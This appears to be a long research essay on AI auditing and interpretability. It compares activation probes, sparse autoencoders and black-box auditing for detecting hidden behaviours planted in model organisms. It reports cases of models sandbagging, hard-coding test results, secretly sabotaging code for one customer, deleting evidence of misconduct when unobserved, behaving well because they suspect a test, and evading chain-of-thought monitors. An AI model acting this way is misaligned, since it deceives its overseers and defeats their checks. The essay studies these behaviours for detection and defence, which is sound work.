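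A better account of how models deceive might fix this, but the clearest recent improvement came from better examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind could raise it by up to 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose the best probe for each kind after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew in advance which kind to expect. They would need a sharper definition of the problem and suitable examples, the two things the independence view expects a detector to depend on.

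A labelled dictionary of features doesn't automatically provide a detector either, because the labels may not identify which features to monitor. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features labelled as deception failed to detect clear cases of strategic lying. Some patterns across SAE features did separate different kinds of response in insider-trading scenarios when the researchers ignored the labels. The automatic labels may have been poor, or strategic lying may be spread over many features.

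### What features reveal without labels

Nanda thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected, and the experiments in which SAE probes did poorly also contain examples of this.

While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues looked for SAE features that separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. One of the best features responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training its final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the winning plain probe's success, so the comparison understates how useful the SAE was.

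Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they read the sentences where the feature and the labels disagreed, most really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels. In another dataset, which mixed text by people with text by ChatGPT, a punctuation feature led them to notice that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

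In both cases, the researchers later got the same result without an SAE. For the ChatGPT texts, they ran a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. So an SAE wasn't necessary for these discoveries, which rules out the strong form of dependency here too. But the researchers first made both discoveries with SAEs, and Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using only plain probes. An SAE also separates several patterns that a single probe would blend together.

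This is the best evidence here that work on enumeration helps detection, though only in the weak sense. It helped by improving the training data, which didn't require a complete list, or even an SAE for the model under test, since researchers can use one model's features to inspect data for another. An SAE might have shown the firm whose probe had learned to respond to program length that length was the main difference between its two sets of examples. That would have helped the firm build a better probe for the flaws it already had in mind. But finding the link to Tarn would have required an example in which the backdoor was active, or a search through the features for something nobody had asked about.

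### What a probe leaves behind

Progress from detection to enumeration is harder to find. A linear probe consists of one direction in the activations and a threshold, so even a perfect probe adds only one direction, for a concept that somebody had already named. The SAEs in Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments, by comparison, have between about 16,000 and a million features. A probe's direction also doesn't have to be a feature of the model. Smith and colleagues suggest that their probe for harmful intent may combine a great many concepts. If it does, adding it to a list of the model's basic parts would make the list less accurate.

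The probe gets the same score whether its direction represents one concept or a mixture of fifty, so training does not push it to separate those concepts. Training also doesn't record which part of the model produces the signal or how the model then uses it. Someone who wanted a complete list would have to start over with a different method. Good probes can even slow that work, since their success in this experiment contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to give SAEs lower priority.

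A good probe can still show that a list is incomplete. If a probe detects harmful intent less well in the activations an SAE has rebuilt than in the originals, the SAE has lost something that matters. Google DeepMind found such a drop, of 0.04 to 0.05, on unfamiliar requests, and this result is more specific than an overall reconstruction error. Researchers could use many such probes to test each new dictionary for lost concepts. But this works only for concepts they have thought to label, so a dictionary could pass every test and still have no entry for Tarn.

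## Whether black-box methods find hidden behaviour as well

The detectors compared so far all read a model's activations. A black-box auditor only asks the model questions and reads what it writes. If this finds hidden behaviour just as well, people could achieve targeted detection without any interpretability, and detection would hardly count as a step in interpretability's progress towards stronger assurance. Researchers have tested this mainly on model organisms, which are trained to hide a known behaviour, because they can score an auditor's answer only if they know what the model is hiding.

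### Auditing games

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game as often as needed.

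Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others invent citations about AI safety. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing a fictitious model that behaves this way. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

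The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

It could always chat with the model. Three other black-box tools gave it more control: it could write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, or give the model plain text to complete outside any conversation. In some runs, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these tools. The white-box tools included SAE features, steering, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

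| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Other white-box tools sometimes helped. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations, the white-box tools made almost no difference, and where the training against confession was stronger,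 they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

These results favour black-box methods, but much of the advantage came from the helper model. Without it, the same black-box tools were no better than ordinary chat. The SAE and the activation oracle read activations from only 50 generic prompts, so they could easily miss a feature that is active only in special circumstances. The benchmark therefore partly compares varied prompts with fixed ones.

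One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the Tarn Logistics backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when a helper prompted the model to write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

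The firm with the coding model could try the same approach and have the model write customers' requests. But half of the conversations used to train the models taught by example showed the hidden behaviour, so Anthropic researchers were bound to be prominent. Tarn sends only one request in two million, so a model that reproduced the usual mix would have to write about 1.4 million requests for an even chance of naming Tarn at least once. A few hundred doctored training examples might improve those odds, but nobody at the firm would know what to look for in the samples.

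Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely. It may also help white-box tools. In earlier work they cite, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after such training identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

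### Secrets a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in another version a man. A second gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

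Black-box methods again did best. The auditor found the user's gender and the encoded instruction over 90% of the time when the researchers asked for the secret directly and wrote the beginning of the model's reply, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Almost every method did poorly with direct questions about the secret word, although asking for the word in another language improved the results.

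The white-box tools were SAEs and the "logit lens", which converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions. They usually helped the auditor, though less than the black-box methods did. To check that the tools were detecting the secret, Cywiński and colleagues also ran them on the original model, which had no secret. The results didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

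White-box tools do worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using the knowledge it is hiding. When a model refuses to reveal the user's gender, for example, what it knows about the user's gender may not appear in the activations at all. The tools have more evidence to work with when the model is doing the task for which it needs the secret. Similarly, if someone asks the coding model whether it sabotages any customer, the activations may reflect only the denial.

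The ranking also depends on how researchers make their model organisms. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the gender and secret-word models was all related to the secret. The activations became biased towards the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret-word model. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and that advantage disappeared. The models may also be too easy for black-box methods, since a person might extract their secrets through ordinary conversation.

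### Models that underperform on purpose

Black-box methods did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during an evaluation, which could lead developers to underestimate how dangerous they are. A red team prepared five models. Cedar performed like a much weaker model on most tests unless its prompt contained a hidden trigger, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators.

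A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes much like Apollo's, but it relied mainly on the black-box methods. It classified one model correctly. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, and was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging. One of those, Yew, was a copy, padded to look bigger, of a small model that the team already knew to be harmless. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

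The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many of the tests and more consistently high than any other model's. But the team couldn't establish what the probes were responding to, and some of the red team's harmless habits also set them off. The probes didn't work on Oak, where the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the trigger restored its full performance. The blue team's own checks revealed this failure, so the team wasn't misled.

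This is the best result here for white-box detection, but the rules favoured white-box methods. The red team could train its models against black-box monitoring but not against white-box detectors. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models, raised some suspicion about the other and produced no false alarms. The success of black-box methods therefore depended heavily on how hard the red team tried to defeat them.

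In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores improved. A model that was hiding an ability tended to recover it, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But harmless models sometimes also improved, by ten percentage points in one case, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed the method would have raised the score by about 35 points.

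Training a model requires access to its weights, so the most effective method was white-box in that sense, but it involved no interpretability because nobody had to know what any weight or activation meant. The game is evidence that access to a model's weights can help with detection even where understanding them contributes little.

### Accuracy and cost

A firm that wants to check every request also has to consider cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with language models that read a conversation's text. Both had to identify conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on quite different material, much of it from real users.

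The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They required about a millionth of the computation, because the model had already produced the activations while answering. The largest monitors were more accurate. When each method wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best monitor caught 55%. If 100 of a firm's 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, each method would also raise about 99 false alarms.

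Training the probes on a few examples from the setting where the firm will use the detector improved them enough to beat the best prompted monitor, though McKenzie and colleagues didn't try the same training on the monitors.

The two methods also work well together. The team ran a probe on every conversation, passed the ones whose scores were least certain to a monitor, then averaged the two scores. The combination usually beat either method alone, even when the monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two methods make different mistakes. Adding a probe to the strongest monitor didn't improve accuracy, but the pair came close to matching that monitor with much less computation.

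This is good evidence that probes save money, but it is little evidence about hidden behaviour, because anyone who reads a conversation about a medical emergency can see that the stakes are high. But a program missing one input check looks the same whether the omission was sabotage or a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only in a model's activations.

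### Claude Sonnet 4.5

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves much the same during an audit as it does elsewhere. Anthropic had reason to doubt this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the tests, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical and apparently escape notice. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct during maintenance, when the system wouldn't record the deletion. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

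But in over 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might have reflected better values, or only its suspicion that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

Anthropic's researchers searched the model's activations for SAE features that had become more active on such tests during training, and found several that seemed relevant, including one for fake or suspicious content. They also derived directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for a statement that the AI was having a conversation from those for a statement that it was undergoing a test. They then repeated the scenarios while steering the model away from each feature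 and direction in turn.

All these interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though most left the rate between 0% and 5%. Steering the model away from ten random SAE features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply damage from the steering. In one scenario, the model hadn't mentioned a test even before the intervention, yet it deleted the incriminating files afterwards. This suggests it may have recognised some tests without saying so, which reading its answers wouldn't have revealed.

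Google DeepMind presents the case as one in which interpretability repaired a failed evaluation. By its account, the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested, and steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. Nanda also stresses that the method was simple, since subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another could be enough. The system card supports a more limited claim, because 8–9% is the highest rate that any intervention produced, on one set of scenarios.

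Other tests gave considerably different results. In a set of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did. Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, and in a test about financial crime the rate stayed at zero. If steering removed all of the model's awareness, that awareness could explain up to about three-quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 in the first set of scenarios, but only a small part in the sabotage set. The share could be larger if some awareness remained.

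Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, and that its alignment had also improved for other reasons. Its researchers couldn't rule out that their directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case the steering would have weakened both. They also noted that recognising a test needn't involve strategy, since it might simply remind the model of its principles.

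The model's written answers, which are black-box evidence, revealed a problem with the tests. Steering, a white-box method, then gave a rough estimate of how much the problem mattered, which the answers alone couldn't provide. More realistic scenarios might also have provided that estimate, and Anthropic took the results as a strong reason to build more realistic tests. It also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

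In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. White-box methods can measure a model's awareness of testing, but that awareness can also affect them. If a model's activations differ between tests and real use, a probe that developers have checked only on tests may behave differently after release.

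### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this chain of thought is often an easy way to catch misbehaviour, since the text may reveal a plan to cheat. Google DeepMind relied on this method to investigate Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Access to the chain of thought is one of the main reasons to expect black-box monitoring to match interpretability.

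In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this evidence had weakened in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI measured it with and without an incentive for the model to evade the monitors.

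OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that models of this class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But that comparison comes from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and the Sonnet 4.5 case shows that such results can be harder to interpret when a model is aware of being tested.

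Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They worried more about this than about whether the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

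If the trend continues, comparisons from 2025 will overstate what black-box monitors can do. White-box methods wouldn't automatically replace them. A probe has more to find when a model does more of its reasoning in its activations, but developers still need labelled examples, and they get some of these from the chain of thought. They also use the chain of thought to check what a probe has found. If models write less about their intentions, white-box detection could therefore become both more necessary and harder to validate.

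### From equal detection to separate goals

The evidence against a strong research dependency is fairly good. Auditors using black-box methods found many planted behaviours without any list of features, and usually found more than they did with the available white-box tools. Detection in these cases didn't depend on interpretability, so it can't have depended on enumeration.

A defender of the ordered view could answer that none of these experiments reaches the reliability that Hubinger's level 4 requires. The best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of runs, even though every model had a hidden behaviour to find. On the hardest models to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Black-box methods may be ahead when reliability is low but unable to reach high reliability, and today's white-box methods may be unable to reach it either.

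The model organisms also don't behave well throughout an audit, as a deceptively aligned model might. Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to deny a behaviour, but it still occurred whenever the right situation came up. Deceptive alignment is the strongest reason to look inside a model, because the model's activations might show that it had recognised the test even if its behaviour didn't. Sonnet 4.5 offers limited support for this, since steering exposed behaviour that the unaltered model didn't show. But the researchers' main clue was that the model kept writing about being tested, which a deceptive model would have reason to avoid.

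White-box tools can also help with detection by suggesting what to test, even if they don't outperform black-box tools in any of these comparisons. In one type of AuditBench model, trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. The model's own answers confirmed the bias, so the finding didn't depend on trusting the SAE. The SAE wasn't necessary, though, since two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

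The blue team in the sandbagging game had no such proof for its probes. To win, it had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough, and a high probe score wouldn't have persuaded many people when its meaning was uncertain. So the team set aside its best evidence about Cedar. In the second phase, training on one example produced a jump in Cedar's test scores, which was easy to understand. If the team had been able to use both methods from the start, it could have used the probe to decide where to look first.

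The hard part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Another AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE revealed a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The firm with the coding model is in a similar position. It could send the same request in the name of each of its 40,000 customers, compare the resulting programs, and find that the one for Tarn lacks an input check. This black-box test is easy to run, but only someone who already suspects that the customer's name matters would think to run it. A white-box tool that linked customers' names to input checks would be enough to raise that suspicion, even if it didn't single out Tarn.

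Those 40,000 requests would settle only whether the model has a backdoor triggered by customers' names. Another backdoor might depend on the date or the programming language, and the firm would need a new idea to find it. AuditBench has the same limit. A run succeeds when one of ten guesses matches the planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may have other faults inherited from Llama. An auditor with a perfect score would have found one behaviour per model, but would have no list of what else each model might do. Black-box methods have no obvious way to produce such a list, so matching white-box methods at detection would not settle whether interpretability can achieve enumeration.

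## Whether finding features leads to a complete list

Enumerative safety is the plan to check a complete list of a model's features for dangers, including ones no auditor has thought of. SAEs already produce lists with millions of entries, but researchers disagree about whether making the lists longer brings them closer to complete.

### From a list to a claim about the whole model

Researchers can't get a complete list of a model's features by checking its neurons one at a time, because under superposition a single neuron can respond to several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that listing a model's features and undoing superposition amount to the same task. Knowing every feature's direction is usually enough to work out which features are active, and being able to unpack the activations into features means already having the list.

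A complete list of features would be far shorter than a list of everything a model can do. A network with 1,000 features that are each on or off has 2^1000 possible states, too many to test, but its feature list has only 1,000 entries. Olah hopes that researchers could "enumerate over" a complete set of features to cover all of a model's behaviour, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

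To apply the plan to the coding model with the Tarn Logistics backdoor, the firm would decompose the activations in every layer and find out what each feature responds to and what it causes. It would then claim that nothing in the model weakens the code for any customer. The claim fails if the list of features has gaps. Even if the list is complete, the claim can fail if people can't judge the whole model from its parts.

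### What an SAE is trained to do

An SAE converts a model's activations, x, into feature activations and then tries to rebuild x from them. In the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the activation of feature i is

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i),

which is zero unless x points far enough in the direction e_i. The reconstruction adds up a second set of directions, d_i, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

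x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Training adjusts the directions and the constants b_i and c to minimise

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ ].

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, averaged over the training text. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any one input, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of d_i, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i, without changing the reconstruction. Newer "TopK" designs instead keep only the K largest feature activations for each input.

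This loss does not measure whether the list is complete. Because the loss is an average, training favours features that reduce the error often. Tarn accounts for one request in two million, so a feature for Tarn would barely change the average, even if it controlled everything the model did for that customer.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported on SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, presumably came partly from features the SAEs had not found and partly from the sparsity penalty, which is known to make active features look weaker than they are. The size of the error doesn't show how much comes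 from each.

When the team changed a feature's activation to see how Claude would respond, it added the remainder back unchanged, so Claude was still running partly on activations that the list didn't describe.

### Missing boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on it had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in text. Only about 12 million of the SAE's 34 million features were working, meaning that they became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had a roughly even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion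 tokens.

Suppose each request to the coding model and the finished program together take up 500 tokens and name the customer once. Tarn's name then appears once in a billion tokens, and the firm would need about 80 times as many working features as the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had. If the firm instead trained its SAE on equal numbers of requests from all 40,000 customers, Tarn's name would appear once in 20 million tokens, and about 20 million working features would give an even chance of finding it. But this helps only if the firm thinks of balancing the customers, and a backdoor triggered by a rare date would still be rare in the new data.

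A concept can also be present without having its own feature. As Templeton and colleagues point out, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But the list would have no entry for the city, so a reader would have to know which combination to look for.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. Some features may also be spread over several layers, so no single layer would contain them in full. Finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would have taken much more computing power than training Claude did. More efficient training would reduce the computing power needed, but the team also had no estimate of the total number of features and didn't know how it would recognise a complete list.

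### Different seeds, different lists

If a model has one true list of features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of their weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if both its directions, e_i and d_i, closely matched. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. With 131,072 features each, SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

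Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

The overlap between SAEs can help show how many features remain unfound, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping it twice and counting the animals caught both times. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features appeared in just one. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of turning up in any other SAE, only about 1% of one SAE's features would be missing from the other eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The trend also suggested that each additional SAE would keep adding new features, so the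 pooled list showed no sign of becoming complete.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found two distinct groups of features. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details, such as parts of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

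But the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the activations. Each run seems to divide this region into features differently. In an artificial test with known features, SAEs again recovered the region but not the individual features. So an SAE can miss the true list of features even when one exists.

A list of regions might therefore be reproducible even though a list of features isn't. It would be harder to use, because a person can check whether a feature responds to Tarn's name but not whether a region with hundreds of dimensions is safe. Unstable features also have little effect when averaged over ordinary text, but so would a feature for Tarn. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that recurred most. These SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, but selecting features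 that recur makes a list more reliable without making it more complete.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on various amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough to come close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the feature lists will converge as the data grows, under certain conditions. One condition, which more data can't bring about, is that the best solutions to the training problem all contain the same features.

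Agreement across seeds also depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an activity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Sensible labels don't show that an SAE has found something real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations.

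### Splitting and stable atoms

A larger SAE can also split one feature into several. A San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet became two features in the next size and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues (2025, summarised by Gerasimov and colleagues) argue that SAE features aren't "canonical" units, because they vary with the size of the dictionary. If San Francisco can have one entry or eleven, it isn't clear how many entries a complete list should have.

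Specific features can also keep general ones from activating. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature is active instead. In the coding model, a general feature for missing input checks might stay inactive on Tarn's programs for the same reason. Someone monitoring that feature would conclude that no checks were missing.

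*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case that longer lists do approach a definite one. The paper assumes that a model represents every text as a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and proves that this list is then unusually hard to replace. If the texts are varied enough, any shorter list that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

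Real SAEs are probably too small to hold the full list and describe the activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary with m features recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where p_i is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The result assumes that no two atoms always occur together and that the SAE allows a suitable number of active features. As a dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary should recover the most common atoms first and keep them as it adds rarer ones.

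Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single set of numbers instead of writing a reply. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, usually produced no matches and never more than 15%.

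Some general features that had split as the SAEs grew returned in the largest ones. The splitting disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so it may partly result from restricting them too much. A feature in one smaller SAE mixed mathematical transforms with the Transformers franchise, and a larger SAE had separate features for the two. If this pattern holds for language models, splitting is a temporary stage as dictionaries grow, and San Francisco could eventually have a stable general entry as well as specific ones.

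This is compatible with the disagreement between seeds, because a larger dictionary can keep the common features while adding many that wouldn't appear in another run. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the shared features were 42% of 32,768 (about 14,000) in one model and 30% of 131,072 (about 39,000) in another. Although the models differ, the figures show how the number of shared features could grow while the proportion falls.

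The theory is less encouraging about rare features. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. Simulations recovered many more atoms than guaranteed, but an atom for Tarn would still be among the last recovered. The theory also provides no way to tell how many atoms there are, so a firm that had found a million wouldn't know how many were left.

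### Whether everything is a feature

Peng and colleagues' starting assumption is part of what a Google DeepMind researcher, writing in a personal capacity, calls the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations, that these directions account for everything a model computes, and that people can understand each one by itself. There is now good evidence for a weaker claim, that networks represent many concepts this way. Enumerative safety depends on something close to the strong hypothesis, because a list of features can't cover whatever a model does by other means.

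The researcher, who works on SAEs, gives several reasons for doubt. One is that longer lists may only record more combinations of the same features. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A large SAE might instead learn a feature for each of the nine combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it could learn 10,000 features where the model uses 200. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one feature for every example in its training data, and reading the list would be no easier than reading the data.

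Peng and colleagues' theory partly answers this. A small dictionary with one entry for "tree beside a sidewalk" would describe a lone tree poorly, so it does better with separate entries for the two concepts. But their proof that SAEs recover atoms applies to dictionaries smaller than the true list, and nobody knows how long that list is.

Some features may not be single directions. Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that networks contain irreducibly nonlinear features. If a model represented the time of year as a position on a circle, for example, an SAE could divide the circle into four seasons or twelve months, and neither would be the correct list. SAEs with different seeds might divide it differently, which could explain some of their disagreement. If such features exist, a larger dictionary could only approximate some of what an SAE leaves out, using more and more pieces,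 because that part isn't a set of missing entries.

A further doubt is that a model may do things without representing them. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The program stores its choice, but the reasons for it may not be recorded anywhere except in the whole search. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their offspring, though nothing in them represents that goal. A language model could likewise mislead people through the interaction of many ordinary processes, without activating any feature for deception.

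Perfect reconstruction wouldn't remove this doubt. It would preserve all the activations that one layer passes to the next, but a rule such as how a knight moves might exist only in the weights that act on them. These arguments are a problem mainly for anyone who wants a guarantee. The DeepMind researcher thinks they matter much less to people who want examples of worrying behaviour, because many important things do have their own directions.

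### Harmless parts

Even with a complete list, the firm would have to find out how features act together, since the ones for Tarn and for missing input checks are harmless by themselves. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, biological weapons and backdoors in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened the backdoor feature, the model wrote a backdoor into a program. But they warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features.

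The firm could narrow the search by examining only the pairs of features that are active together in its ordinary traffic. If 300 features are active at once, they form only about 45,000 pairs. But Tarn's name and the missing check occur together only when Tarn sends a request, so this method would need examples of the harmful behaviour, and enumeration was supposed to work without them.

The firm could instead look for connections between features in the weights. Templeton and colleagues were increasingly worried about this approach, because packing many features together also makes them interfere with one another, which may make circuits hard to read. They expected attention heads to have a similar problem.

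### Newer ways of taking a model apart

Circuit tracing is meant to show how features combine, but each circuit it finds explains a particular behaviour. In Amodei's example, the circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin explains one kind of answer. That circuit is made of features, so it can't include anything the feature dictionary has missed.

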